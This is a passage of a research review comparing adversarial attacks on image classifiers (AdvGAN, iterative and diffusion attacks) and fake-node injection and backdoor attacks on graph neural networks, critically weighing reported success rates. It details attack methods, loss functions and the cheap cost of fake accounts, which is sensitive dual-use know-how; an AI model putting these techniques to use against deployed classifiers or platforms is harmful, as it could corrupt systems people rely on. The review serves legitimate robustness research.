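All three attacks made their examples against the undefended version of each model, and the test then fed those examples to the defended version. The test therefore measures transfer between the two versions rather than how well AdvGAN can attack a defended model. An attacker who knew about the defence would train the generator against it, which can make a large difference. Wiyatno and colleagues recount that several defences accepted at a major machine-learning conference in 2018 were broken soon after the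 acceptance decisions. These defences hid useful gradients from the attacker, and attacks designed with this in mind got past them.

The optimisation baseline was also at a disadvantage. It searches for the smallest change that gives the target label the highest logit, and Xiao and colleagues set its confidence margin to zero, so the target label only had to score slightly higher than the others. The resulting image lies just across the undefended model's decision boundary, so a model with a slightly different boundary will often classify it correctly. A larger margin would have produced bigger changes within the same pixel budget, and these would probably have transferred better. AdvGAN also used a margin of zero, but its generator does not search for the smallest change to each image, and its loss does not penalise the size of perturbations within the bound.

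The rates probably also include ordinary errors, meaning images the model would misclassify without an attack. Every attack in the table has its highest rate against iterative training, which is generally considered the strongest of the three defences. Ordinary errors would explain this, since models trained this way usually misclassify more unaltered images. The black-box tests also suggest that the rates include these errors. When the FGSM examples came from the Wide ResNet instead of the ResNet itself, the rate against iterative training barely changed, from 22.8% to 23.0%. If the defended ResNet misclassifies about 20% of images without an attack, AdvGAN fooled it on roughly one image in ten.

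### The MNIST challenge

Mądry and colleagues published an MNIST classifier trained with iterative adversarial training and invited others to attack it. Xiao and colleagues report that AdvGAN lowered the classifier's accuracy to 88.93% in the white-box setting and to 92.76% in the black-box setting, where it took first place.

| Attack | Accuracy kept | Images misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, white-box | 95.23% | 4.77% |
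| PGD, white-box | 93.66% | 6.34% |
| Optimisation, white-box | 91.69% | 8.31% |
| AdvGAN, white-box | 88.93% | 11.07% |
| AdvGAN, black-box | 92.76% | 7.24% |

AdvGAN was the best attack in this comparison, but the classifier still labeled almost 90% of the images correctly. The errors include any images the model would have misclassified without an attack. This is a fairer test than the transfer tests on defended models because the white-box attacker had access to the robust model itself. Even so, AdvGAN's success rate fell from about 98% on an undefended MNIST classifier to about 11% on this one.

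The GAN-made attack beat PGD by just under 5 percentage points. PGD's result depends on the number of steps and random starting points, so a gap of that size does not show that generators are inherently better at attacking robust models.

### Newer generators against iterative attacks

The most useful comparison of current methods is a benchmark in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026). It tests more than a hundred attacks on the same 1,000 ImageNet-type images and lets each pixel change by at most 16 of 255 levels. The tests measure transfer, which is how well attacks made using one model, normally ResNet-50, work on others. The other models include convolutional networks, which analyze an image by combining local patterns, and vision transformers, which divide it into patches and relate them to one another.

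The table gives average success rates for some of these attacks. It leaves out ResNet-50, because success on the surrogate is not transfer.

| Attack | Type | Seven undefended models | Five defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE-AdvGAN | Trained generator | 50.7% | 51.2% |
| DSVA | Trained generator | 68.9% | 42.1% |
| CDTP | Trained generator | 76.7% | 54.3% |
| LTP | Trained generator | 87.5% | 52.7% |
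| DiffAttack | Diffusion model | 45.2% | 43.6% |
| MI-FGSM | Iterative | 34.3% | 31.5% |
| MEF | Iterative | 86.7% | 60.3% |
| OPS | Iterative | 96.5% | 82.0% |

Whether generators beat iterative attacks depends on the iterative attack. MI-FGSM, a method from 2018 that repeats the FGSM step and smooths its direction, does worse than every generator in the table. MEF, which looks for perturbations that keep working when the image shifts slightly, does about as well as the generator LTP on undefended models and better against defences. OPS, which computes its gradients under many random transformations, beats every generator. The benchmark gives all attacks the same pixel budget but does not equalise computation, so its results don't reflect the generators' speed.

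Success rates also differ widely between architectures, which the averages don't show. LTP fooled the three convolutional networks at least 98% of the time but the standard vision transformer only 53.5%. GE-AdvGAN, a descendant of AdvGAN, fell from about 90% on two of the convolutional networks to 12.1% on one of the transformers. DSVA, introduced in *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025), trains its generator on features from two vision transformers to close this gap. It did slightly better than LTP on the standard vision transformer, at 56.3%, but much worse on the other three. OPS, which uses no generator, reached 90.6% on the standard vision transformer.

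Success rates against defended models need the same caution as in the AdvGAN tests, because Wang and colleagues count every misclassified image as a success. On their adversarially trained model, LTP scored 41.1% and GE-AdvGAN 41.2%, but even the weakest attacks in the benchmark scored around 39%, so nearly all of those errors probably have nothing to do with the attack. Generators did far better against a defence that tries to remove the perturbation with a denoising network, and LTP scored 97.3% against it. The average over five defences therefore includes one that LTP defeats almost completely and others that it hardly affects.

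Several of these generators are not GANs in AdvGAN's sense. LTP trains its generator to push a classifier's internal features as far as possible from those of the original image, then reduces the perturbation to fit the budget. It has no discriminator to check whether the image looks real. CDTP has a component called a discriminator, but it is trained in advance, whereas AdvGAN trains its discriminator alongside the generator. The results are therefore good evidence that training a generator works, but much weaker evidence that training it against a discriminator helps.

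*NAT* (2025) trains each generator to disrupt a single neuron in a surrogate model, instead of a whole layer as LTP does. It uses a budget of 10 levels and tests the generators on other ImageNet classifiers and on three datasets of birds, aircraft and cars. When it allows several attempts, it counts an attack as successful if any one fools the victim, so those rates are not comparable with single-attempt rates. *NAT* also points out that LTP's users need extra models to choose which layer to attack. LTP's high transfer rates therefore depend on somewhat more information than one surrogate provides.

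### Targeted attacks

Making a model output a particular wrong label is harder than making it output any wrong label, and generators lose part of their speed advantage in these targeted attacks. TTP, a well-known targeted method, needs a separate generator for each combination of target label and surrogate. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) calculates that a full comparison with four surrogates and 1,000 ImageNet classes would take 4,000 generators. It instead used ten ready-made generators and limited the comparison to ten target labels.

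*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) compared iterative attacks with TTP and another generator, C-GSP, at budgets of 8 and 16 levels. After a fine-tuning step, the iterative attacks transferred about as well as the generators and better to some victims. The generators lost much more of their success at the smaller budget. The proposed explanation is that generators draw patterns that resemble the target class, such as fragments of its typical shapes, and these patterns are less convincing when faint. Iterative attacks can use changes that mean nothing to a person, so they depend less on a large budget.

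Targeted tests also help separate real attacks from ordinary errors, because a classifier rarely makes the exact mistake that an attacker has chosen. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, eight of nine iterative attacks had targeted success rates of 0.2% or less on the adversarially trained model, while the ninth, OPS, reached 45.2%. The low rates are consistent with the view that the untargeted success rates of roughly 40% on that model come mostly from ordinary errors, although targeted attacks would succeed less often anyway.

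### Diffusion models instead of GANs

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from noise and removing it in small steps. To attack a photograph, an attacker can run some of these steps backwards to get a noisy version, change that version slightly, and then use the model to remove the noise. Because the model has learned to produce natural images, it tends to turn the change into something plausible, such as a different texture. The model has the same role here as a GAN's generator in latent-space search.

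*IDATA* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds its perturbation 20 steps back in a 50-step diffusion process, changing only the coarse structure of the noisy image. It then adjusts the perturbation over 20 rounds, using gradients from a surrogate model. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, ten other models misclassified an average of 62.7% of the altered images. The figure was 60.9% for DiffAttack, an earlier diffusion attack, and 48.7% for PI-FGSM, an iterative attack on pixels. The models already misclassify about 11% of unaltered images, so all three figures overstate the attacks' effect.

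The diffusion attack was also harder to remove. The DiffPure defence adds noise to an image, then removes it with a diffusion model before classification. When Pan and colleagues used a different surrogate and attacked that same model through DiffPure, their attack's success rate fell by 6.8 points, while that of an iterative pixel attack fell by 52.4 points. But a pixel attack can still succeed against this type of defence, as OPS did with a score of 88.9% in the 2026 benchmark.

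The two studies disagree about how strong DiffAttack is. Both used 1,000 ImageNet-type images, with ResNet-50 as surrogate and MobileNet-v2 as victim, but Pan and colleagues report a score of 77.1% and Wang and colleagues report 51.3%. Wang and colleagues apply a common pixel budget, which may explain part of the gap, but the scores for PI-FGSM also differ by about 16 points between the studies. A difference of a few points between attack scores from separate papers therefore means very little.

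The highest rates come from an attack that queries the victim during the denoising. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, try small variations at each of the last few steps and read the victim's probabilities. From these they estimate which change would favour the most likely wrong label, apply it and continue denoising. They report the accuracy that victims keep:

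| Attack | Eleven ordinary models | Four adversarially trained models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 83.2% |
| DiffAttack | 39.4% | 43.9% |
| APA-GC, the best transfer-based attack tested | 17.7% | 16.5% |
| Query-based attack, up to 720 queries per image | 12.1% | 9.6% |
| The same, steered towards a rival class | 6.1% | 5.5% |

Adversarial training hardly helped against this attack, though it helped much more against AdvGAN. This is probably because the attack has no limit on the final change to each pixel, whereas adversarial training usually prepares a model only for small pixel changes. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether diffusion models are better than GANs at attacking within a fixed limit on pixel changes.

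Without a pixel limit, the true label is also less certain to stay the same. Chen and colleagues measure image quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a whole set of images with those of a reference set. Unaltered images score 57.8, the query-based attack 59.6 and the steered version 67.4, where lower is better. But FID does not measure whether a particular photograph of a dog still shows a dog. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that steering towards a rival class can add features of that class, so some of the steered attack's extra success may come from images whose true label has changed.

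Diffusion models have largely replaced GANs in unrestricted attacks of this kind. Chen and colleagues describe them as the main source of realism for such attacks, and none of the methods they compare is a trained GAN generator. Diffusion models have not replaced GANs in attacks that need to be fast, because a diffusion attack runs a large model several times for each image and often optimises or queries as well. AdvGAN's main advantage was that it needed only a single pass. Under the benchmark's shared pixel budget, DiffAttack also transferred much less well than LTP.

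### Success rates of latent-space search

Searching the latent space of an ordinary GAN succeeds less often on the simple datasets. With the scoring rule described earlier, Nesmachnow and Toutouh's evolutionary search succeeded 35% of the time on MNIST and 75% on CIFAR-10. With a simpler rule, which rewards only images that leave the classifier unsure about every class, it succeeded 24% of the time on MNIST and 58% on CIFAR-10.

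These percentages are not comparable with AdvGAN's. AdvGAN's rate is the share of given images that it turned into adversarial examples, while Nesmachnow and Toutouh divide by every image that the search generated, 1.5 million on MNIST. Early images from a search are mostly ordinary digits and count as failures. Once the search finds an image that works, it can produce many near-copies, each counted as another success. The rate is therefore a poor measure of how likely an attacker is to find at least one adversarial example. By that standard the method did well, because it found some for every class. Difficulty varied widely between classes, though. Under the better rule, the searches found 108,399 successful 3s but only 1,698 successful 9s.

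The evolutionary part contributed less than one might expect, since a simple local search with the same number of evaluations found only 22% fewer successes on MNIST and 27% fewer on CIFAR-10. The larger uncertainty is still whether the images are adversarial at all, and the 75% rate could fall considerably under human labelling like that of Maryam and colleagues.

Newer searches use other kinds of latent space. Khine and colleagues criticise an earlier GAN-based search, Latent-HSJA, because its GAN cannot reproduce an arbitrary photograph exactly and covers only one type of image, such as faces. Their search uses an autoencoder trained on ImageNet, and they report that it also works on photographs of places and faces without retraining. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), which also searches a generative model's latent space, reports 71.3% success on a vision transformer with ResNet-50 as surrogate,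 21.8 points above the best rival it tested, an iterative attack called BFA. Beating BFA does not make latent search the strongest option, because in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues BFA reached only 52.7% on a vision transformer, while OPS reached 90.6%.

### How much depends on the test conditions

A budget of 16 levels is large by current standards. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) describes it as relatively easy for strong attacks and notes that newer tests use 8 or even 4. The targeted generators did much worse when the budget was halved, so LTP might not stay nearly tied with MEF at 4 levels.

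Most "black-box" transfer tests also assume that the attacker knows the victim's training dataset and list of labels, as *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) observes. A surrogate and a victim that were both trained on ImageNet have a lot in common, even if their architectures differ. CDTP relaxes this assumption by training its generator on images such as paintings or cartoons and then attacking ImageNet classifiers. *NAT* relaxes it by testing on classifiers for other datasets. A private company's classifier, with unknown training data and its own labels, would be harder to attack than most of the classifiers in published tests.

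A generator trained with an undefended classifier's gradients can fool that classifier on nearly every image within a small limit on pixel changes, and this is the best-supported result on images. There is also good evidence that these attacks transfer to other undefended convolutional networks, at least when each pixel can change by up to 16 levels. Transfer to vision transformers varies too much between methods to say that generators achieve it in general. Against adversarially trained models, the generators tested here under such limits caused few errors beyond those the models already make on unaltered images. Diffusion attacks succeed much more often on these models because they use a looser definition of an acceptable change, and only human labelling could show how many of their images still count as adversarial examples.

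## The view that the method carries over to graphs through fake nodes

Researchers who think the GAN method carries over to graphs mostly use it to make fake nodes. Four designs published between 2018 and 2025, Greedy-GAN, GAFNC, CANA and JANUS, add new nodes to a graph and use a discriminator to make them resemble real ones. In most tests, the attacked model's error rate rises sharply. These results are good evidence that GAN-style training can work on graphs, but weaker evidence of how powerful the method is, because the attack budgets differ widely and most of the attacked models are GCNs.

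### Why fake nodes suit a GAN

An attacker who wants to change an existing account's profile or links on a social network has to break into the account or the company's servers. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Fake Node Attacks on Graph Convolutional Networks*, proposed the easier approach of registering new accounts and linking them to existing ones. *GRAPHTEXTACK* (2025) makes the same argument for graphs whose nodes carry text.

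New accounts are also cheap. Researchers at the University of Cambridge found that verifying a fake account by text message cost an average of $0.26 in the US and $4.93 in Japan in the year to July 2025. At those prices, verifying twenty accounts, the number of fake nodes in GAFNC's main tests, would cost about $5 in the US and $99 in Japan. Linking the fake accounts to real ones may be harder. Anyone can follow a public account, but a friendship usually needs the other person's agreement, and the four designs assume that the attacker can create links without it.

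Adding nodes also makes it easier to argue that the true label stays the same. A paper on genetic algorithms is still about genetic algorithms after a fake paper cites it, because its own words have not changed. Latent-space attacks on images could change the true label, and one turned a tree into a tower. The argument is weaker when the label, such as a user's community, depends on links.

The argument for using a discriminator is that a fake node is made from scratch. An image attack makes a small change to a real photograph, which preserves most of what made it look real. A fake node's features and links are all new, so limiting their number does not make them plausible. Wang and colleagues point out that a node is easy to spot if it links to every other node or has every feature set to 1. A discriminator can learn subtler signs from the graph, since each of Cora's 2,708 documents is an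 example of a real node.

A generator trained without a discriminator or similar check tends to produce outliers. In *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) studied attacks that attach small groups of new nodes, called triggers, to some of the training nodes, so that the trained model gives a chosen label to any node with a trigger. Two earlier attacks of this kind, both with trained generators, succeeded 86.6% and 92.3% of the time on PubMed, a citation graph of 19,717 medical papers. Both rates fell to 0% when an outlier detector removed the most unusual 3% of the data. Zhang and colleagues explain that the attacked model memorises unusual triggers more easily, so an unconstrained generator learns to make them. They trained their own generator against an outlier detector, which has much the same role as a discriminator.

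### Adding a discriminator to a greedy search

Greedy-GAN, the earliest of the four designs, edits the fake nodes to maximise

$$J(A', X') + c \, L\big(D(X'), Y\big)$$

Here $A'$ and $X'$ are the adjacency and feature matrices with the fake nodes included, and $Y$ records which nodes are fake. The attack score $J$ sums, over all targets, how far the victim's highest logit exceeds the true class's logit. $L$ is the discriminator's loss, which is high when the discriminator confuses real and fake nodes, and $c$ is its weight. The discriminator trains to lower $L$, while the attacker tries to raise the whole sum.

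As written, $J$ is zero and has no gradient for any target that the victim still classifies correctly. The working version presumably compares the true class with the highest-scoring wrong class.

The fake nodes start with no features and no links to other nodes. At each step, the attacker computes the gradient of the sum for every possible link and feature of the fake nodes, then switches the one link and the one feature with the largest gradients on or off. This works even though links are discrete, because the gradient only ranks the options and every change is a full switch between 0 and 1. After 100 steps, the attacker updates the discriminator 10 times, and the cycle repeats.

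Suppose that adding the word "protein" to a fake paper has a gradient of 0.60 for the attack score and −3.0 for the discriminator's loss, because the word makes the paper easier to recognise as fake. For "learning", the two gradients are 0.40 and 0.5. If the discriminator's gradient is weighted by $c = 0.1$, the value used in the main experiments, the totals are 0.30 for "protein" and 0.45 for "learning". The attacker therefore adds "learning", whereas it would add "protein" if there were no discriminator.

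Greedy-GAN has a discriminator but no generator network. Its search edits the fake nodes directly, so it must start again for each new group of targets and lacks AdvGAN's main advantage, speed on new inputs. The discriminator receives only the nodes' features, so the links depend on the attack score alone, however large $c$ is. The search also needs the victim's gradients, so it is a white-box attack.

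In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues attacked 100 random nodes at a time. They added 2.5% fake nodes, with an average of ten links each, then measured the GCN's accuracy on the targets. They tested both the standard GCN and a version that takes a plain average of each node's neighbours.

| Graph and GCN version | No attack | Random fake nodes | Greedy-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, plain average | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.05 |
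| Cora, standard | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| Citeseer, plain average | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.07 |
| Citeseer, standard | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.03 |

Random fake nodes did little damage, so the attack's success came from its choice of features and links. However, the same search did about as well without a discriminator.

The budget was also larger than 2.5% sounds. On Cora it comes to about 68 fake nodes and 680 links, or one new link for every eight existing ones. That allows almost seven new links per target, while the average document has four links. In a larger test on the plain-average GCN, Wang and colleagues attacked all of Cora's test nodes with 10,000 fake links, nearly twice the number of real ones. Greedy-GAN cut accuracy from 0.84 to 0.11, but random fake nodes cut it to 0.34.

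Making the features realistic weakened the attack only a little. On Cora, accuracy stayed between 0.04 and 0.08 for every value of $c$ up to 10, and rose to 0.33 only at 1,000. One reason may be that the discriminator doesn't restrict the links.

Nodes with many links were much harder to attack, which is consistent with the earlier averaging example. In one run on Citeseer, the GCN's accuracy under attack was 0.04 on nodes with up to five links, 0.67 on those with 11 to 20, and 1.0 on those with more than 20.

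Fake nodes also worked on a much larger graph, made from 232,965 Reddit posts. The attack targeted GraphSAGE, a GNN that samples a few neighbours of each node instead of using them all. Using fake nodes to attack single nodes reduced its accuracy from 0.98 to 0.07, whereas changing existing links reduced it only to 0.95. This result supports node injection more than GANs, because the attack probably had no discriminator. Wang and colleagues did not use Greedy-GAN on single nodes in their main tests, because a discriminator would overfit to the three fake nodes involved.

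### Generating features and learning links

GAFNC is closer to an ordinary GAN because it has a generator network. Jiang, He and colleagues designed it to corrupt a GNN during training (*Camouflaged Poisoning Attack on Graph Neural Networks*, 2022). The generator turns noise into the features of fake nodes, and a separate component learns which links to give them. The discriminator is a GCN, so its output depends on a fake node's links as well as its features.

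Many graphs have features that can only be 0 or 1, such as whether a paper contains a certain word. GAFNC's generator computes a score between 0 and 1 for each word, and a threshold converts the score to 0 or 1. A score of 0.7 always includes the word if the threshold is fixed at 0.5, but includes it 70% of the time if the threshold is random. A threshold has no useful gradient, so training passes the gradient through it as if its output changed smoothly with the score.

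GAFNC learns the links through an edge mask, which assigns a number to every possible link of a fake node. One penalty keeps the total small, so that the fake nodes don't have too many links. Another pushes each number towards 0 or 1 by penalising uncertainty. Before weighting, this second penalty is 0.69 for a value of 0.5 and 0.20 for a value of 0.95. The mask leaves the links between real nodes unchanged.

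The whole system trains on

$$\min_{D, \Phi} \; \max_{G} \;\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{GNN}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}$$

where $\Phi$ is the victim. In AdvGAN the victim stays fixed, but here it trains alongside the other networks. It tries to reduce its classification loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{GNN}}$ on the altered graph while the generator tries to increase it. This avoids retraining the victim from scratch after every change to the fake nodes.

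Jiang and colleagues write that their attack needs no access to the training data. The attacker doesn't need permission to change the existing data, but must be able to read the real nodes' features and links because the discriminator trains on them. The attacker also needs the victim model's gradients. Someone who can only open accounts on a platform would have neither the data nor the gradients.

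The experiments added 20 fake nodes to each graph and used a two-layer GCN as the victim. The global attack is meant to cause as many errors as possible, while the targeted attack is meant to make the GCN classify nodes of one class as another chosen class.

| Graph | Errors, no attack | Errors, random fake nodes | Errors, global attack | Success, targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 15.0% | 21.5% | 48.8% | 71.4% |
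| Citeseer | 31.0% | 32.0% | 69.7% | 71.7% |
| PubMed | 12.2% | 41.8% | 51.6% | 53.7% |
| Amazon | 6.1% | 13.6% | 36.9% | 40.5% |

The paper's text gives average success rates of 71% and 74% for the two attacks, but the rates in the table average 52% and 59%. The larger figures appear to be the increase over the clean error rate, divided by the final rate. Jiang and colleagues also state that fake nodes made up at most 0.44% of any graph, but that figure is the average, and the share was 0.8% on Cora.

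Twenty nodes are very few for an attack on a whole graph, and on Cora and Citeseer GAFNC did far more damage than random fake nodes. The PubMed result is less impressive, because random fake nodes accounted for three-quarters of the increase in errors. GAFNC limits links through a penalty instead of a fixed cap, so even a few fake nodes could change the graph substantially.

### Judging a fake node with its neighbourhood

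A fake node with ordinary features can still look odd where the attacker puts it, as a fake paper on neural networks would among papers on genetics. *Adversarial Camouflage for Node Injection Attack on Graphs* (Tao, Cao and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with CANA, whose discriminator receives each fake node together with all the nodes within two links of it and the links among them.

This also makes the problem more like the one on images. A single graph becomes thousands of small graphs, one around each node, and the discriminator classifies each as real or fake. The discriminator is a graph isomorphism network (GIN), a type of GNN that is good at telling whole graphs apart.

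CANA is an add-on for existing node injection attacks. The existing attack produces the fake nodes, and CANA changes its loss to

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}} + \alpha \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} + \beta \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{div}}$$

The first two terms correspond to AdvGAN's. The attack loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}$ is a surrogate model's probability for the true class minus its highest probability for any other class. If these probabilities are 0.6 and 0.3, the loss is 0.3, and if they change to 0.2 and 0.7, the loss falls to −0.5. The GAN loss falls as the discriminator's output for the fake nodes' neighbourhoods moves towards "real".

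The third term, the diversity loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}}$, replaces AdvGAN's hinge loss, since a new node has no original to measure a perturbation from. It rewards differences between the fake nodes' neighbourhoods. Without it, the attack could find one convincing fake node and copy it hundreds of times. Each copy might fool the discriminator, but the group would be easy to notice. AdvGAN has less need for this term because each of its outputs starts from a different image.

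Whether CANA has a generator network depends on the attack it extends. Tao and colleagues combined it with PGD, TDGIA and G-NIA. PGD and TDGIA optimise the fake nodes directly for the chosen targets, while G-NIA trains a network on some nodes and then uses it to make fake nodes for others. G-NIA with CANA is a close graph counterpart of AdvGAN because it has a trained generator, a discriminator and a classifier to fool.

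The tests used part of an Amazon co-purchase graph, part of a Reddit graph and a citation graph of 169,343 computer science papers. Tao and colleagues measured misclassification under five outlier detectors and two defences, and averaged the seven results. For G-NIA, the averages were:

| Graph | No attack | G-NIA | G-NIA with CANA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon products | 23.8% | 25.5% | 50.9% |
| Reddit | 10.3% | 11.7% | 43.1% |
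| Computer science papers | 30.8% | 32.5% | 35.4% |

CANA raised the average for all three attacks on all three graphs, by 1 to 31 percentage points depending on the graph and the attack. On the computer science papers, it added only 3 points to G-NIA but nearly 20 to PGD. These gains were against victims with some protection. G-NIA alone already made unprotected victims misclassify about 99% of its targets, which left CANA almost no room to improve on it.

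The attack also added a very large number of fake nodes. It targeted 20% of the nodes and added one fake node per target, so the graph of computer science papers received 33,869 fake papers with up to 14 links each. This gives a discriminator plenty of fake examples to learn from, unlike Greedy-GAN's single-node attacks. But adding one fake node for every five real ones could itself attract attention.

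### Training the generator by reinforcement learning

*JANUS* (Zhang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) uses a generator network and a discriminator, and does not need the victim's gradients. It trains the generator by reinforcement learning, which means trying actions and making the successful ones more likely. Each action is a choice of a fake node's features and its link. The reward is the increase in the victim's loss on the target, plus a bonus if the victim gets the target wrong.

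A second network, the critic, predicts the reward. If it predicts 0.3 and the actual reward is 0.8, training makes that action more likely in similar situations, whereas a reward of 0.1 would make it less likely. The attacker needs the victim's outputs to calculate these rewards, but not its parameters. This takes repeated queries, as AdvGAN's dynamic distillation does.

The generator first summarises the target's surroundings, then combines the summary with random noise and a latent code to produce the fake node's features. Next, it scores the nodes that the fake node could link to. The target's existing neighbours get a bonus, because links to them can form triangles, which are common in real networks. The generator's full loss is

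$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{policy}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{info}} + \lambda \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{OT}}$$

The policy loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{policy}}$ is used for reinforcement learning. The adversarial loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ has the same least-squares form as in AdvGAN and comes from a GIN discriminator that distinguishes real graph data from data with generated nodes.

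The information loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{info}}$ trains the generator to produce recognisably different results for different latent codes, each consisting of a category and 15 continuous numbers. An extra network predicts the code from the altered part of the graph, which it could do only by chance if the code didn't affect the generator's output. The codes are meant to capture broad patterns in the graph, but a recognisable pattern isn't necessarily realistic, so the realism has to come from the other losses.

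The optimal-transport loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{OT}}$ keeps the fake node's features close to those of well-connected real nodes near the target. Optimal transport measures the least movement needed to turn one distribution into another, and the calculation is simple here because one of the distributions is a single fake node. Suppose the squared distances from the fake node to three real nodes are 4, 9 and 25. Under the paper's formula, all the weight can go to the nearest node, which gives a loss of 4 and pulls the fake node towards that node alone. The standard definition gives each real node an equal share, so the loss is about 12.7 and the fake node is pulled towards the average of all three. In practice, JANUS uses a smoothed approximation of the loss.

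The main test allowed one fake node and one link per target, with a two-layer GCN as the victim. The paper reports averages over ten runs on eight graphs, including these five:

| Graph | No attack | Best rival | JANUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 19.1% | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| Citeseer | 25.1% | 50.3% | 66.9% |
| Amazon Photo | 17.8% | 34.1% | 41.0% |
| PubMed | 21.9% | 73.4% | 89.5% |
| Amazon products | 23.2% | 97.1% | 98.6% |

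These misclassification rates include the GCN's ordinary errors. If the attacks corrected none of those errors, JANUS changed about half of the GCN's correct predictions on Cora, compared with a quarter for the best rival, a reinforcement-learning attack called G²A2C. This is the strongest of the four results for the size of its budget. But JANUS's advantage varies a lot between graphs, and it almost disappears on the Amazon products graph, where several simpler attacks succeed more than 95% of the time. Removing JANUS's realism losses substantially lowered its success rate on Citeseer.

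A fake node with only one link can have a large effect partly because the GCN gives more weight to neighbours with fewer links. Suppose a target has four real neighbours, each with four links, the average on Cora. Including each node's link to itself, the target has six links after the attack, each real neighbour has five and the fake node has two. The fake node's weight is $1/\sqrt{6 \times 2} \approx 0.29$, about 1.6 times each real neighbour's weight of $1/\sqrt{6 \times 5} \approx 0.18$.

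### Different budgets, similar victims

The four sets of results can't be used to rank the designs, because the experiments allow different numbers of fake nodes and links and assume different kinds of access to the victim model.

| Design | Source of the fake nodes | What the discriminator receives | Budget in the main tests | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy-GAN | Greedy search | Features | About 68 nodes with 10 links each for 100 Cora targets | Victim's gradients |
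| GAFNC | Generator and edge mask | Features and links | 20 nodes for the whole graph | Victim's gradients |
| CANA | An existing attack | Each fake node's neighbourhood | One node per target, with up to 3, 7 or 14 links | A surrogate |
| JANUS | Generator | The altered part of the graph | One node and one link per target | Victim's outputs |

Greedy-GAN's victim got 95% of the targets on Cora wrong (an accuracy of 0.05), a higher error rate than JANUS caused. But Greedy-GAN had almost seven links per target and the victim's gradients, while JANUS had one link and no gradients. GAFNC's victim trained on the fake nodes, whereas the main tests of the other three attacked models that were already trained. CANA's averages also come from protected victims. Only *JANUS* directly compares any of the four, and it reports that its attack caused more misclassification than TDGIA with CANA against two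 defences.

The tests also cover few kinds of victim model. GAFNC's experiments and JANUS's main test used two-layer GCNs, and Greedy-GAN's tests used little else. A GCN gives a large weight to a fake node with few links, but other GNNs may not. Graph attention networks, for example, learn how much weight to give each neighbour. Most of the graphs are also small, and a single new link matters a lot on sparse ones such as Cora and Citeseer. CANA's graph of computer science papers is much bigger, and G-NIA with CANA had its weakest result there.

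### Newer attacks without a discriminator

The closest successor to JANUS reaches similar success rates without a GAN. TIRBA, the attack in *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks*, also trains a generator by reinforcement learning and adds one node with one link. It finds the class that the victim model ranks second for the target, then moves the fake node's features towards the average for that class. On Cora, it raised a GCN's misclassification rate from 19.8% to 63.8%. It also reached misclassification rates between 51.1% and 69.1% on three other kinds of GNN, which is broader evidence than JANUS's main test provides.

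TIRBA's score on the GCN is 3.1 points higher than JANUS's, but the two attacks have not been compared directly. G²A2C, which appears in both papers with the same budget on Cora, scored 39.1% in one and 33.1% in the other, so differences in test conditions could easily explain a 3-point gap. *PEANUT*, another node injection attack from 2026, needs no surrogate, reinforcement learning or repeated optimisation for each graph.

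TIRBA's experiments measured only misclassification, so they do not show that a discriminator is useless. The attack limits how many features a fake node has but does not test whether the node looks real, and TIRBA leaves stealthier attacks to future work.

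## The view that an image-style GAN fails on graphs and must be rebuilt

None of the four fake-node designs uses a GAN the way AdvGAN does on images. Greedy-GAN replaces the generator with a search, GAFNC thresholds its outputs, CANA cuts the graph into neighbourhoods, and JANUS trains by reinforcement learning. Some researchers argue that an image-style GAN doesn't work on graphs unless the attacker rebuilds it. The fullest rebuild is GraphAttacker, which Jinyin Chen and colleagues published in 2021. There is a good case that the generator's output has to change, but GraphAttacker's test of an ordinary GAN is weak evidence against AdvGAN because the GAN it tested had no attack loss.

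### Rounding removes small changes

AdvGAN makes small changes to many pixels, and each change has some effect. In a graph, a link is either absent (0) or present (1). A generator can output a score between 0 and 1 for each possible link, but the attacker has to round the scores to get a real graph.

Suppose two possible links have scores of 0.10 and 0.45. Both round to 0, so neither link exists. Raising the first score by 0.30, to 0.40, changes nothing because it still rounds to 0. Raising the second by only 0.10, to 0.55, adds a link, which is the largest effect that changing one score can have.

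AdvGAN's limits on the perturbation don't work on graphs for the same reason. Its MNIST experiments let each pixel change by at most 0.3. If the same limit applied to an adjacency matrix, each 0 could rise only to 0.3 and each 1 could fall only to 0.7, so rounding would restore the original graph. A limit above 0.5 would let every entry flip. The hinge loss has a similar problem because it depends only on the perturbation's norm. Changing 100 entries by 0.2 gives a norm of 2, as does changing four entries by 1, but rounding undoes only the smaller changes.

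Rounding also blocks training. Its output is constant except at the jump from 0 to 1, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The generator gets no signal that a score of 0.45 is closer to adding a link than a score of 0.10. Wang and colleagues said they did not apply FGSM or PGD directly because the links and features of fake nodes are discrete.

### One connected graph instead of many images

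*Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual setting for node classification, in which the whole dataset is a single graph and the model sees the test nodes during training, but not their labels. With only one real graph, a discriminator could memorise it, and the generator's best response would then be to copy it.

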